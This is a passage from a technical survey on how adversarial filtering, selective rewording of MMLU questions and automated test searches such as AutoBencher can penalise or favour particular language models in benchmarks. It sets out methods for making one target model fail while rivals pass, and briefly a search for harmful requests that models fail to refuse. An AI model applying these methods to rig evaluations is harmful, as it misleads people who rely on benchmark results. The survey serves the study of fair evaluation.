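| DeBERTa v3 Large (strongest) | 73.2% | 73.2% |

By contrast, agreement was about 90% on the items the filter removed in its first round, whichever model was the adversary. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the disputed items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They don't object to such items in principle but think it is wrong to mark them against a single official answer. A benchmark could instead collect more labels and test whether a model predicts how people's opinions divide.

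### Items that people write to defeat a model

In adversarial data collection, people write new items while a model answers them, and keep trying until it makes a mistake. ANLI, a test in the same format as MNLI, was built this way in three rounds, the first against BERT-Large and the other two against RoBERTa-Large. Phang and colleagues trained their models on MNLI and SNLI and tested them on ANLI. In the last two rounds, most models scored at chance and the largest DeBERTa models did better, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. This makes sense if the writers kept items on which RoBERTa-Large's preferred answer was wrong.

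AdversarialQA, a set of questions about short texts, gave broadly similar results. Its writers wrote questions against three models separately, and those written against stronger models were harder for nearly all the models. Only two of the adversaries in these datasets were among the 18 models, so this is much weaker evidence of a penalty than the filtering experiment.

### Which effect would help a rival

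An organiser who wants model A to beat model B can make B the adversary and remove the items it finds easy. This predictably penalises B, and the organiser can truthfully say that the test needed to be harder. If A has several rivals, the organiser can filter against all of them. Phang and colleagues suggest using a varied group of adversaries to spread the penalty more evenly, but a group that leaves out only A would concentrate the penalty on A's rivals.

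The noise near chance level is harder to exploit because it favours models at random. An organiser could filter a test with each of 18 adversaries and publish the version on which the favourite happens to rank highest, but that lead would probably not carry over to new items filtered the same way. The noise does help weak models in general, because a strong model's lead shrinks when all models are close to guessing.

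Scores on adversarially built tests may also depend more on luck in training. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of one small language model that differed only in the random seed used in training. The copies' results varied more on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, which the team classes as adversarially constructed, than on other items. The model was tiny by current standards, so a leading model might vary much less.

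A filter can also determine which model wins. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering a set of questions, apparently for training. The developers kept only those that a strong model solved at least 12.5 percentage points more often than a weak one, or that the weak one never solved. They argue that when a weak model beats a strong one, the official answer is often wrong but plausible. The rule is sensible for training data, but in an evaluation it would remove every question on which the "weak" model had done better, and whoever applied it would decide in advance which model to treat as weak.

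### Benchmarks screened against recent models

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is the best-known recent test of this kind. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. A prize pool of $500,000 encouraged people to find such questions. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this standard, and expert reviewers and the organisers reduced these to 2,500.

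The screening models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. These are the scores that Phan and colleagues report on the final set of 2,500 questions:

| Model | In the screen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
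| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

The two highest scores belong to models that weren't used to screen the questions, as we would expect if screening penalised the models it used. But both were newer than most of the others, and they weren't tested on the questions with images. Grok 2 wasn't used in the screening either, and it finished second to last. In *Humanity's last exam*, a contributor's account, Cesare Ardito takes DeepSeek-R1's low score as a sign that the questions are hard in general, since that model did not exist when the questions were screened.

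The scores in the bottom half of the table give little indication of which model is better. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so guessing on those would earn up to 4.8% overall, more than any of the lowest four models scored. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. They attribute the remaining correct answers to inconsistency between attempts, and decided against a stricter filter that would have removed those questions.

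That problem has faded as models have improved. *XYEval* (2026) reports scores on Humanity's Last Exam of 51.8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 46.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 45.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5. None of these models was used in the screening. They could still be penalised to some extent if they tend to make the same mistakes as their predecessors, but we can't tell this from their scores alone.

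The screen may also have collected faulty questions, much as AFLite collected disputed ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that the adversary gets 80% of the sound ones right. The screen keeps 190 sound questions and probably all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. Expert review should then remove some of the faulty questions, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had an official answer that was wrong or physically impossible. Nobody knows how many of the rejected questions had the same fault, so it is unclear how much the screen contributed.

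One possible safeguard is the score for adversarial questions proposed in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024). A question scores well if skilled people are more likely than models to get it right, and loses points if experts disagree about it.

Other builders have used smaller or coarser screens. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes Apex, a set of 12 competition problems that Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 each failed on all four attempts. The builders created it because models had mastered the ordinary competitions. This selection penalizes models from four developers and no others. With only 12 problems, each one is worth more than eight percentage points. The builders say that their proof-writing tests, which have 6 to 12 problems each, are too small to compare models reliably.

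Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) screened whole tasks instead of single questions when they built *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. The team, mainly from Google DeepMind, chose two Gemini models as adversaries, partly because they were fast. They made each of 23 tasks harder, or replaced it, until both models scored below 70% on it. This probably singles out the two models less than filtering question by question, because the questions they get right stay in the test.

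### Companies that screen against their own models

OpenAI has twice filtered a benchmark with its own models and warned that this could put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages. The company tested candidate questions on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and some also on GPT-5. It kept those that most of these models answered unacceptably, to leave room for improvement. It warns that the filter could disadvantage all OpenAI models against other companies' models.

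The questions differ between languages, so OpenAI advises against using IndQA to compare languages and plans to use it to measure progress within one family of models. But the filter can distort that comparison too, because the full filter used GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and only part of it used GPT-5. It therefore probably lowers the older models' scores more, which would exaggerate the improvement from them to GPT-5. A company can't easily use this method to make its own model beat a competitor's, but it can make a new model look better against its predecessors. OpenAI also built some of its safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates aren't typical of ordinary use.

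The other benchmark is FrontierScience, a set of difficult science problems. OpenAI discarded some tasks that its internal models got right, and expects the benchmark to be somewhat biased against those models. *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 still scored 77% on the olympiad-style problems, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%. There are only 100 of these problems, so the two models are practically tied, and the bias could have lowered GPT-5.2's score by several points or not at all.

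### Measurements from 2026

Measuring the penalty properly requires testing the same models on both the items a filter kept and the items it removed. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) did this with 11,990 four-option questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. The filter was meant to remove questions that a model can answer from the options alone, by recognising which one reads like real law. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and dropped a question if the model picked the right option at least five times. That left 8,128 questions, on which guessing would get 25% right.

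| Model | Question hidden: kept items | Question hidden: removed items | Question shown: kept items | Question shown: removed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (adversary) | 20.4% | 80.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 78.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 73.0% | 74.0% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 66.5% | 66.8% | 84.5% |
| Nova Pro | 23.2% | 64.5% | 58.0% | 73.9% |
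| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | 61.0% | 54.0% | 79.0% |

With the question hidden, Haiku, the adversary, scores 60 points lower on the kept items than on the removed ones. No other model's gap exceeds 42 points. Haiku falls below chance on the kept items, while GPT-5.6 still gets half of them right. Ovcharov concludes that filtering against one model does not clean a test for a stronger one.

The two columns with the question shown matter more for a ranking, and Haiku doesn't stand out in them. It scores 23 points lower on the kept items, while Llama 3.3 70B scores 25 points lower. Weighting the two groups by size gives Haiku about 65% on the whole examination and Nova Pro about 63%. After filtering, Nova Pro leads by half a point, but the sample is 600 questions, so the change in order could easily be chance. This kind of filter would give a rival little help in the ordinary examination. A filter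 that removed the questions Haiku answers correctly in the normal way, as Humanity's Last Exam did with the models it filtered against, should lower Haiku's ordinary score more.

Models that resembled the adversary, Haiku, also tended to lose more. With the question hidden, the more often a model picked the same option as Haiku, the larger its gap between removed and kept items. The correlation was 0.89 across 12 models, but much of this comes from one model that answered "A" to nearly everything, and without that model Ovcharov gets 0.58. GPT-5.6 agreed with Haiku less than almost any other model did and had one of the smallest gaps. Someone who wants to favour a particular model would therefore do best to use a rival that makes different mistakes as the adversary.

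Filtering can leave a ranking almost unchanged. *MMGist* (2026) cut a pool of 23,250 questions about images to 7,262 by removing saturated items and those that hardly require looking at the image. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but 25 of them moved by two places or fewer and the top three stayed the same. The gap between the five best and the five worst models grew from 26.9 to 32.3 points. Unlike on the filtered MNLI test, the leading models still scored well above chance, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 65.2%.

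A penalty or an advantage is much harder to find by comparing the finished scores of different companies' models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, examines whether its filter might have inflated the scores of models related to those used for filtering. It compares 15 such models with three unrelated ones and finds a large difference, which it attributes to the strong Claude and GPT models among the 15. That may well be right, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the filter from real differences in safety.

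*TruthfulQA* (2021), an older benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, avoided this difficulty by keeping an unfiltered part. It contains 437 questions filtered against GPT-3 and 380 unfiltered ones, and the paper also reports results for each part separately. Readers can therefore see whether the adversary ranks much lower on the filtered part than on the unfiltered one.

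## Rewording MMLU questions so that one model fails

Filtering a test against a rival shortens it, and the surviving questions may be ones on which people disagree. An organiser could instead keep every question but reword it so that the rival gets it wrong while other models still get it right. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, tried this with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In each run they targeted one language model and looked for small edits that would lower its score without affecting the scores of two reference models. This is the closest counterpart in AI evaluation to the searches that evolved maps against EAX or LKH.

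Kwon, Kim and colleagues had already pursued this aim in 2018. Their paper, *Friend-safe evasion attack*, described an altered input that misleads one classifier while a "friendly" classifier still recognises it correctly.

### The objective and the search

Let Q be a question and y its correct option. The search looks for a reworded version Q′ that meets three conditions:

- M_t(Q) = y: the target answers the original question correctly.
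- M_t(Q′) ≠ y: the target answers the reworded question wrongly.
- M_i(Q) = M_i(Q′) = y for every reference model i: the others answer both versions correctly.

Each success turns a question that all the models get right into one that only the reference models get right. On a test of 285 questions, this lowers the target's score by 1/285, or about 0.35 percentage points. No single question can lower it by more, whereas one map on which LKH kept failing could outweigh thousands of ordinary maps.

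The parts of the evolutionary loop all have counterparts here:

| Part of the loop | Evolving maps to favour EAX | Rewording questions |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A map of 500 cities | A question and its instruction |
| Alteration | Move some cities | Replace a word or change a character |
| Fitness | EAX's score divided by LKH's | The target's probability for the correct option |
| Constraint | None, since any set of points is a valid map | Similar meaning and grammar; reference models still right |
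| End of the search | After 48 hours | When the target fails, or no edits are left to try |

The rewording search's fitness function rewards only lowering the target's probability, whereas the map search's also includes the rivals. The rewording search instead uses the reference models for a check that each new version must pass. It is also greedy, taking the best edit at each step instead of keeping a population of candidates.

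In an invented example, the target model gives the correct option a probability of 80%. Replacing one word lowers this to 60%, and replacing a second lowers it to 30%, with 45% for a wrong option, so the target fails. If a reference model also fails, the search rejects this version and tries another word. Access to the target's internals helps because the drop to 60% shows that the first replacement made progress. A search based only on the target's answers would miss this, since the answer was still correct at that point.

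### Results for three small models

The team used MMLU's development set, which has five questions from each of 57 subjects. The models were Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are open models with seven to eight billion parameters. The team ran them on its own hardware, so the search could use their probabilities directly. The team did not change the four answer options.

After screening 17 existing methods of altering text, Dubrovsky and colleagues kept two. BAE replaces words with others that a language model finds plausible in the same place, and DeepWordBug changes single characters. They ran each method twice, once in its ordinary form and once with the added constraint that the reference models must still answer correctly. These are the accuracies for word replacement in two of the runs:

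| Target of the search | Model | Original questions | Ordinary search | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | **Mistral-7B** | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| | Qwen2-7B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2-7B | **Qwen2-7B** | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.60 | One subject only |

In the figures Dubrovsky and colleagues report, the target lost between 0.06 and 0.14 more than each of the other models, across both methods and all three targets. Yet they write that the ordinary search rarely separated the target from the others by more than 0.05 on average. Some gap is expected, because the ordinary search runs only the target and stops when the target fails. Van Hemert's search also produced a gap between two solvers while running only one of them.

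With the constraint, the attack on Mistral worked as intended. Mistral lost 13 points, Qwen lost nothing and Llama gained two. Llama's gain probably comes from the constraint. The search accepts a new version of a question only if the reference models answer it correctly, so a question that Llama originally got wrong can be replaced only by a version that Llama gets right.

The attack on Qwen turned its 15-point lead over Mistral on the original questions into a 4-point deficit on the reworded ones. But the ordinary search alone cut the lead to 1 point, so the constraint accounted for only 5 points of the 19-point swing. The constraint also did not reduce Mistral's loss, which was 8 points with or without it.

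Changing characters lowered Mistral's score as much as replacing words did, from 0.59 to 0.47 under the constraint, and the other two models did no worse. When the target was Llama, the same method lowered its score by only 6 points.

The team also tried to make a large model do worse than a smaller one from the same family. With word replacement and the constraint, Qwen2-7B fell from 0.74 to 0.58, while Qwen2-1.5B rose from 0.58 to 0.62. The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.59, one point below the 3-billion version. Filtering by AFLite had penalised every model that shared a base with the adversary, but here a close relative did not lose points. The constraint did make the drop smaller, since the large Llama lost 10 points with it and 17 with the ordinary search.

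### How strong the evidence is

Some of the largest apparent drops in the results table are starred, which means that the new scores come from college chemistry alone. The original scores cover all 57 subjects, so the starred figures are weak evidence of how far any model fell. When Llama was the target of word replacement, for example, it scored 0.32 in chemistry, against an original 0.69 across all subjects, but college chemistry may simply be harder. Mistral's starred entry suggests that it is, because a score of 0.40 and a stated change of −0.02 imply an original chemistry score of 0.42, against 0.59 overall. The starred figures also don't show whether Qwen dropped below Llama as well as Mistral in the run that reversed the ranking.

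The full set is also small, at 285 questions, so the luck of which questions were chosen typically shifts a score near 50% by about 3 points. Qwen's loss of 27 points is far too large to be chance, but Mistral's final lead of 4 points is only about 11 questions. An organiser could repeat that lead on the same questions, because the models ran without randomness, but might not get it on a different 285.

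A further doubt is that the team scored the edits on the same models that had guided the search. Perhaps the edits spared the two reference models only because the search had checked those two. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons*, a later study with newer models, tested this by adding models that the search never ran. The targets were Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on the full development set:

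| Models | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Reference models used in the search | At most 0.04 |
| Models the search never ran | At most 0.10 |

The unseen models lost more than the protected ones, but the target lost at least 28 points more than any of them, so most of the damage was specific to the target. The losses are also much larger than those of 2025, and they don't depend on a single subject.

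### Why lowering a score is easier than raising it

Dubrovsky and colleagues also trained a language model to paraphrase whole questions. It wrote five versions of each, and the target and reference models answered them. Half of a version's score depended on the target getting it wrong, and half on the reference models keeping their previous answers. The team then trained the paraphrasing model to write versions more like the best ones than the worst, and repeated the cycle up to three times. The target was a newer Qwen model, given as Qwen2.5-7B in the main text and Qwen3-8B in an appendix.

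Before this training, the best paraphrases lowered the target's score by 6 points and the other two models' scores by 4 and 5, so they were hardly selective. After three cycles, the target's score had fallen 10 points, from 0.81 to 0.71. After the second cycle, the target scored 0.72, while Mistral had lost 1 point and Llama had lost 4 points. The target still led Llama by 12 points, so the paraphrases had not changed the models' ranking.

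Raising the target model's score was harder. It rose by only 5 points, to 0.86, and only when the team gave the target 95% of the weight. Among the other models, Mistral rose from 0.52 to 0.55, but Llama fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Dubrovsky and colleagues treat the fall in Llama's score as a drawback, because they wanted the reference models' scores to stay the same, but someone who wants the target to look good would welcome it. The target's lead over Llama grew from 17 points to 38, and that 21-point shift is larger than the 19 points Qwen2-7B had lost relative to Mistral. A search for a large signed gap can succeed by raising the target's score or lowering the rival's, so it will mostly find ways to make the rival fail.

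Part of the reason is arithmetic. A model that scores 81% has 81 points to lose and 19 to gain. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured both directions by rewording 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 versions per problem. These are three of their eight models on MMLU:

| Model | Right in every wording | Right in the original | Right in at least one wording |
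|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.4% | 81.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.4% | 62.2% | 92.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.2% | 54.8% | 92.4% |

The choice of wording could lower GPT-OSS-20B's score by 58 points but raise it by only 16. Mistral's score could fall by 41 points or rise by 38, which is nearly equal. On a set of hard mathematics problems where Mistral scores 9%, it could gain 38 points and lose only 9. So the balance between possible gain and loss depends on the model's score, and a model that does badly on a difficult test has more to gain than to lose.

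Luck partly explains the figures in the last column. On a question with four options, a model that guessed at random on each of 20 wordings would almost certainly be right at least once, so the 92.4% doesn't show that Mistral knew the answers. A supporter could still use the lucky wordings, because a model that runs without randomness gives the same answer to the same wording every time.

An odd word can distract a model from an answer it knows, but rewording can't supply a fact the model never learned unless it contains a hint, which would help the reference models too. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), paraphrasing MMLU questions lowered the scores of 28 of 34 models and raised only one, though nobody had chosen the paraphrases to lower scores.

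When models share the same weaknesses, it is hard to reword questions so that only one model fails, whichever model is the target. Thakur and colleagues found that the same kinds of rewording tend to do the most damage across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. Models lost 48.9% of their correct answers when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions, and 11.7% when blank space was added. But two models that are equally vulnerable to one kind of rewording, such as persona framing, can still fail on different questions, and a search can use those questions to separate them.

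### Whether the reworded questions still mean the same

Finally, when the aim is to lower a score, an edit that spoils a question can count as a success. If the new wording changes the correct answer but the key stays the same, a model that answers correctly loses the mark. The constraint catches many such cases, because the reference models must still agree with the key, but it can miss some. For example, a question might ask which of four cities lies in the north of Italy, and the search might change "north" to "south". If two reference models still answer "Milan" and the target correctly answers "Naples", the search records a selective failure by the target.

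Dubrovsky and colleagues checked meaning and grammar automatically and report no human review. The paraphrases they print look harmless. For example, "Large triplet repeat expansions can be detected by" becomes "How can large triplet repeat expansions be identified?" The word replacements are more doubtful. The team notes that many edits inserted rare or out-of-place words, such as "altitude" in a technical context, and that paraphrases often drifted from the original meaning when the constraint on the reference models was looser.

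Older studies also give reason to doubt word replacement. In *BAE* (2020), which introduced the method, human readers rated altered texts below the originals, and the paper warns against relying on an automatic similarity score. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), paid raters generally disagreed that replacements made by BAE and three similar methods preserved the meaning of the original word. Readers in *How do humans perceive adversarial text* (2023) gave texts with replaced words an average of 2.11 out of 4 for keeping the original meaning. These studies used other tasks and older target models, so their scores don't transfer directly to the MMLU questions.

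Ordinary paraphrases preserve a question's meaning much more often. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), five people judged about 1,250 pairs of questions from four benchmarks, and in each benchmark they accepted more than 92% as asking exactly the same thing. We would expect this difference if a search for failures also collects broken questions. Automatic checks may not remove those questions. *SPARTA* (2025) inspected 310 pairs by hand and found that its automatic detector often accepted adversarial paraphrases that had changed the meaning. *JevAdvBench* (2026) used a stricter automatic review, which rechecked every edit that fooled a model and kept only 5,586 of 7,802 candidates.

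Li (2026), in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning*, warns that without an audit, studies of reworded prompts can mix real model errors with errors caused by invalid rewordings. For the selective edits, the available evidence suggests that this mixture depends on which model is targeted. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* reports, based on manual inspection, that Qwen3.5-9B more often failed after crude replacements that damaged the words identifying a question's subject, while Gemma-3-12B failed after milder changes, such as near-synonyms and changed capitalization. Gemma's losses are therefore better evidence that a sound question can single out one model, because an unknown part of Qwen's may come from questions that no longer make sense.

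### Closed and stronger models

A company that wants to lower a competitor's score usually can't read the competitor's internal probabilities. Dubrovsky and colleagues present the paraphrase generator as a solution, but they built it from a copy of the target, which only the owner of a closed model could do. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* also reports an experiment that targeted Gemini-2.5-Flash, a closed Google model. Other experiments tested selective improvement and the difficult GPQA Diamond science questions. All showed the same general pattern. The Gemini result suggests that full access isn't essential, though that experiment was smaller than the main ones.

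With stronger models, an organiser may not need a search at all. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without aiming at any model. These are the average losses, in percentage points, from the most harmful alteration of each kind:

| Alteration | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words and similar noise | 9.32 | 6.49 |
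| Added context, such as a persona | 4.75 | 1.56 |
| Extra characters around the question | 0.77 | 1.87 |
| Paraphrase | 5.66 | 0.38 |

An organiser could shift the gap between the two models by about 5 points in favour of Claude Opus 4.5 by publishing a paraphrased version, or by about 1 point in favour of GPT-5 by surrounding the questions with stray quotation marks or blank lines. Among the cases that a language model or human experts judged, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. But GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the gap might be smaller in normal use, and both models have since had stronger successors.

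Untargeted rewording seldom changes a long leaderboard much. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the rankings of 47 older open models on original and paraphrased questions. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Romanou and colleagues report that a single alteration changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases, but they count any swap between two close models, and their alterations include typos and stray characters. Paraphrasing lowered the same six models' scores by little more than a point at most.

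To see how large a bias would change a ranking, Xiao and Cheng simulated an unfair advantage for half of the models on half of the items. The order changed noticeably only when the advantage reached about 16 points on those items. Mistral lost 13 points and Qwen lost 27 over the whole test, so their losses are large by this standard.

The same comparison of wordings could expose the tuning. A model that has lost 13 points or more through selective edits will recover them on the original questions, while the reference models will score about the same on both. Xiao and Cheng estimate that their method can detect differences of 3 to 5 points. The comparison requires the original wording, however. MMLU's is public, but an organiser who writes a new test can tune the wording before anyone else sees it. An inspector would then have to paraphrase the published questions and check whether one model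 improves much more than the others.

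## Searching for tests that separate models without naming a winner

Some programs search for tests that separate AI models, or that most models fail, without anyone specifying which model should win. Their objectives are symmetric, meaning the value stays the same if two models swap names, whereas a signed gap would change sign. A search that rewords questions to make one model fail, by contrast, needs its target from the start.

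Treating the models symmetrically removes the most direct way to favour one. But each of these programs also depends on something a person chooses, such as the models that guide the search or the pool of questions, and that choice can still favour one model.

### AutoBencher

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, search over topics instead of single questions. A language model, GPT-4, does most of the work:

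1. GPT-4 proposes five topics within a subject, such as "important events in World War II". Its prompt lists the topics tried so far with a test model's accuracy on each, and asks for topics that will lower that accuracy.
2. The program drops every topic that isn't salient, meaning important enough to test. For factual subjects, the topic's Wikipedia article needs at least 500,000 views.
3. GPT-4 writes 50 questions with answers on each remaining topic, using Wikipedia articles.
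4. The test model answers the questions without seeing the articles, and its accuracy goes into the list for the next round.
5. After eight rounds, all 17 models in the study answer the questions on every topic. The program picks the topic with the highest objective, and GPT-4 writes several hundred questions on it.

The articles let GPT-4 write questions that it couldn't answer unaided. When Li and colleagues had it write economics questions without the articles, the two best models got every question right.

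The objective in step 5 has three parts:

- difficulty = 1 − the highest accuracy of any model
- separability = the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean
- novelty = 1 − the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those predicted from earlier benchmarks

objective = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

The predictions come from a linear regression, and the factor of 10 puts separability on the same scale as the other two. Novelty is high when a usually weak model does well or a usually strong one does badly.

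The models date from early 2024 or before, so the results are dated. On average, the rank correlation with earlier benchmarks fell by 27% and the best model's accuracy by 22%. But the mathematics test separated the models less than existing tests did, and the multilingual test was much easier.

The most striking case was Gemini Pro, then one of Google's leading models. It scored 48% on Fordism (Henry Ford's system of mass production) and 26% on the Permian extinction, while Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, scored 57% and 35%. To find out whether the topics or GPT-4's particular questions caused such results, Li and colleagues paid people to write new questions on the same topics. These are Gemini Pro's ranks among the 17 models:

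| Topic | Earlier benchmarks in the subject | GPT-4's questions | People's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordism | 6th | 15th | 15th |
| Permian extinction | 7th | 14th | 5th |
| Secret societies | 6th | 16th | 8th |

Only Gemini Pro's weakness on Fordism clearly remained when people wrote the questions. Li and colleagues conclude that the topics do reveal new patterns, because the rankings on people's questions also differed from those on earlier benchmarks. But two of Gemini Pro's three large drops seem to have come mostly from the original questions rather than the topics. People wrote only about 50 questions per topic, so luck could also have changed Gemini Pro's rank by several places.

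Errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain the drops. Crowdworkers compared the factual answers with Wikipedia, and computer science students checked the mathematics. They found errors in about 5% of answers overall, with rates of 3.3% in economics and 6.7% in science. If every error had taken a mark from Gemini Pro and given one to Mistral-7B, each would have shifted the gap between them by two marks. The total shift would be 6.6 points at the economics rate, less than the 9-point gap on Fordism. At the science rate it would be 13.4 points, enough to account for the 9-point gap on the Permian extinction, but it is unlikely that every error favoured Mistral-7B.

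### One term away from a signed gap

To make this search favour a chosen model, an organiser only has to replace separability with the target's lead:

lead = accuracy of the target − highest accuracy of any reference model

The effect shows on two topics with invented accuracies:

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 70% | 35% |
| Rival A | 50% | 70% |
| Rival B | 45% | 50% |
| Rival C | 35% | 45% |
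| Separability | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lead of the target | **+0.20** | −0.35 |

Both topics have a difficulty of 0.30. If each has a novelty of 0.40, the original objective gives both a score of 1.7. Replacing separability with the lead changes the scores to 2.7 for topic 1 and −2.8 for topic 2. The proposal loop already searches for topics on which the test model does badly, so the organiser can use the main rival as the test model without writing new code.

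The salience rule would still keep out obscure topics, so the organiser couldn't build an economics test around a minor theory that only the target could answer questions about. But it would allow Fordism, whose article has about 500,000 views, and the Permian extinction, with 1.6 million. The rule applies to topics, not to individual questions. People rated AutoBencher's economics questions slightly more important on average than MMLU's, but they gave the lowest rating, "no importance", to about 10% of AutoBencher's questions and 2% of MMLU's. The rule would also let the organiser present a test on Fordism as a test of economics, which would make the test a tuned suite.

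An organiser could favour one model without changing the objective. When Li and colleagues added some randomness to GPT-4's word choice, the search found a different economics topic, international disputes over rare-earth elements, which was about as novel and difficult as Fordism. One run of the search costs about $15, so an organiser could run it 20 times with the same symmetric objective and publish the topic on which the favoured model does best.

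### Which models guide the search

The choice of test models matters even if nobody intends to favour anyone. Li and colleagues also used AutoBencher to find harmful requests that models fail to refuse. The search ran five test models, and ten models then took the finished test. The table compares their refusal rates with those on HarmBench, an existing set of harmful requests:

| Model | Guided the search | HarmBench | AutoBencher |
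|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 98.1% | 89.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 89.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 84.9% | 57.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Yes | 45.1% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | No | 82.9% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 72.7% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | No | 64.0% | 74.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 63.3% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B | No | 23.3% | 30.7% |

All five models that guided the search did worse on this test than on HarmBench, and four of the other five did better. The exception was GPT-4o, which is closely related to two of the models that guided the search. GPT-4 Turbo led Llama 3 70B by 26 points on HarmBench but trails it by about 15 on this test. Li and colleagues think the Llama models did well because the search had never targeted their weaknesses. The test measures safety rather than capability, but the mechanism is the same as in adversarial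 filtering, where the score of the model used as the filter falls most.

Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025) designed a successor, *ArenaBencher*, partly to avoid this. They argue that a search against one model finds items that defeat that model but may be trivial for others. Their program rewrites the items of an existing benchmark, and another language model checks each new version and its answer. A random group of models (three from a pool of nine, for example) then attempts each version, and the program keeps the versions with the highest average loss. The program uses every model in the pool about equally often, but it still does not select versions for their difficulty to models outside the pool.

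Liu and colleagues measure fairness by how evenly failures fall on the models:

fairness = 1 − (average distance between the models' failure counts and their mean ÷ number of items)

If three models fail 20, 40 and 60 of 100 items, their average distance from the mean of 40 is 13.3 and fairness is 86.7%. But when each item is marked right or wrong, a model's failure rate is 1 minus its accuracy, so this fairness is exactly 1 minus separability. Liu and colleagues want to improve both, but no revision can do so. The measure also doesn't show whether a model is favoured or better, since in either case it would fail less often than the rest.

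Other recent work automates more of the search. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches the Internet for the hardest topics. It mostly samples the topics that have seemed hardest so far and sometimes tries one at random, so it needs to explore only 6% of the possibilities. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that AI agents can now run the whole process of building a benchmark, but when left alone they produce tests on which models score close to the maximum. The results improve only when a person specifies what to build and how, so that person still has a large influence on the test.

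### The maximum discrepancy competition

Another way to find informative items is to run two models on a large pool of inputs and keep those on which they disagree most. People decide which model is right only after this selection. Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli introduced the idea in 2008 as "maximum differentiation competition", for models that predict continuous perceptual quantities.

In *I Am Going MAD* (2020), Wang, Wang and colleagues adapted it to image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. They collected 168,000 unlabelled photographs from Flickr and ran 11 classifiers on each one. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they selected the 30 photographs on which the two answers were furthest apart, considering only photographs on which both classifiers were at least 80% confident. This gave 1,650 selections in total. The distance between two answers depended on their meaning,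 so "chihuahua" was close to another breed of dog and far from "watermelon".

Five graduate students then judged whether each photograph contained the objects the classifiers had named. Exactly one classifier was right in 53.5% of cases. Both were right in 32.9%, usually because the picture showed two objects, and both were wrong in 13.6%.

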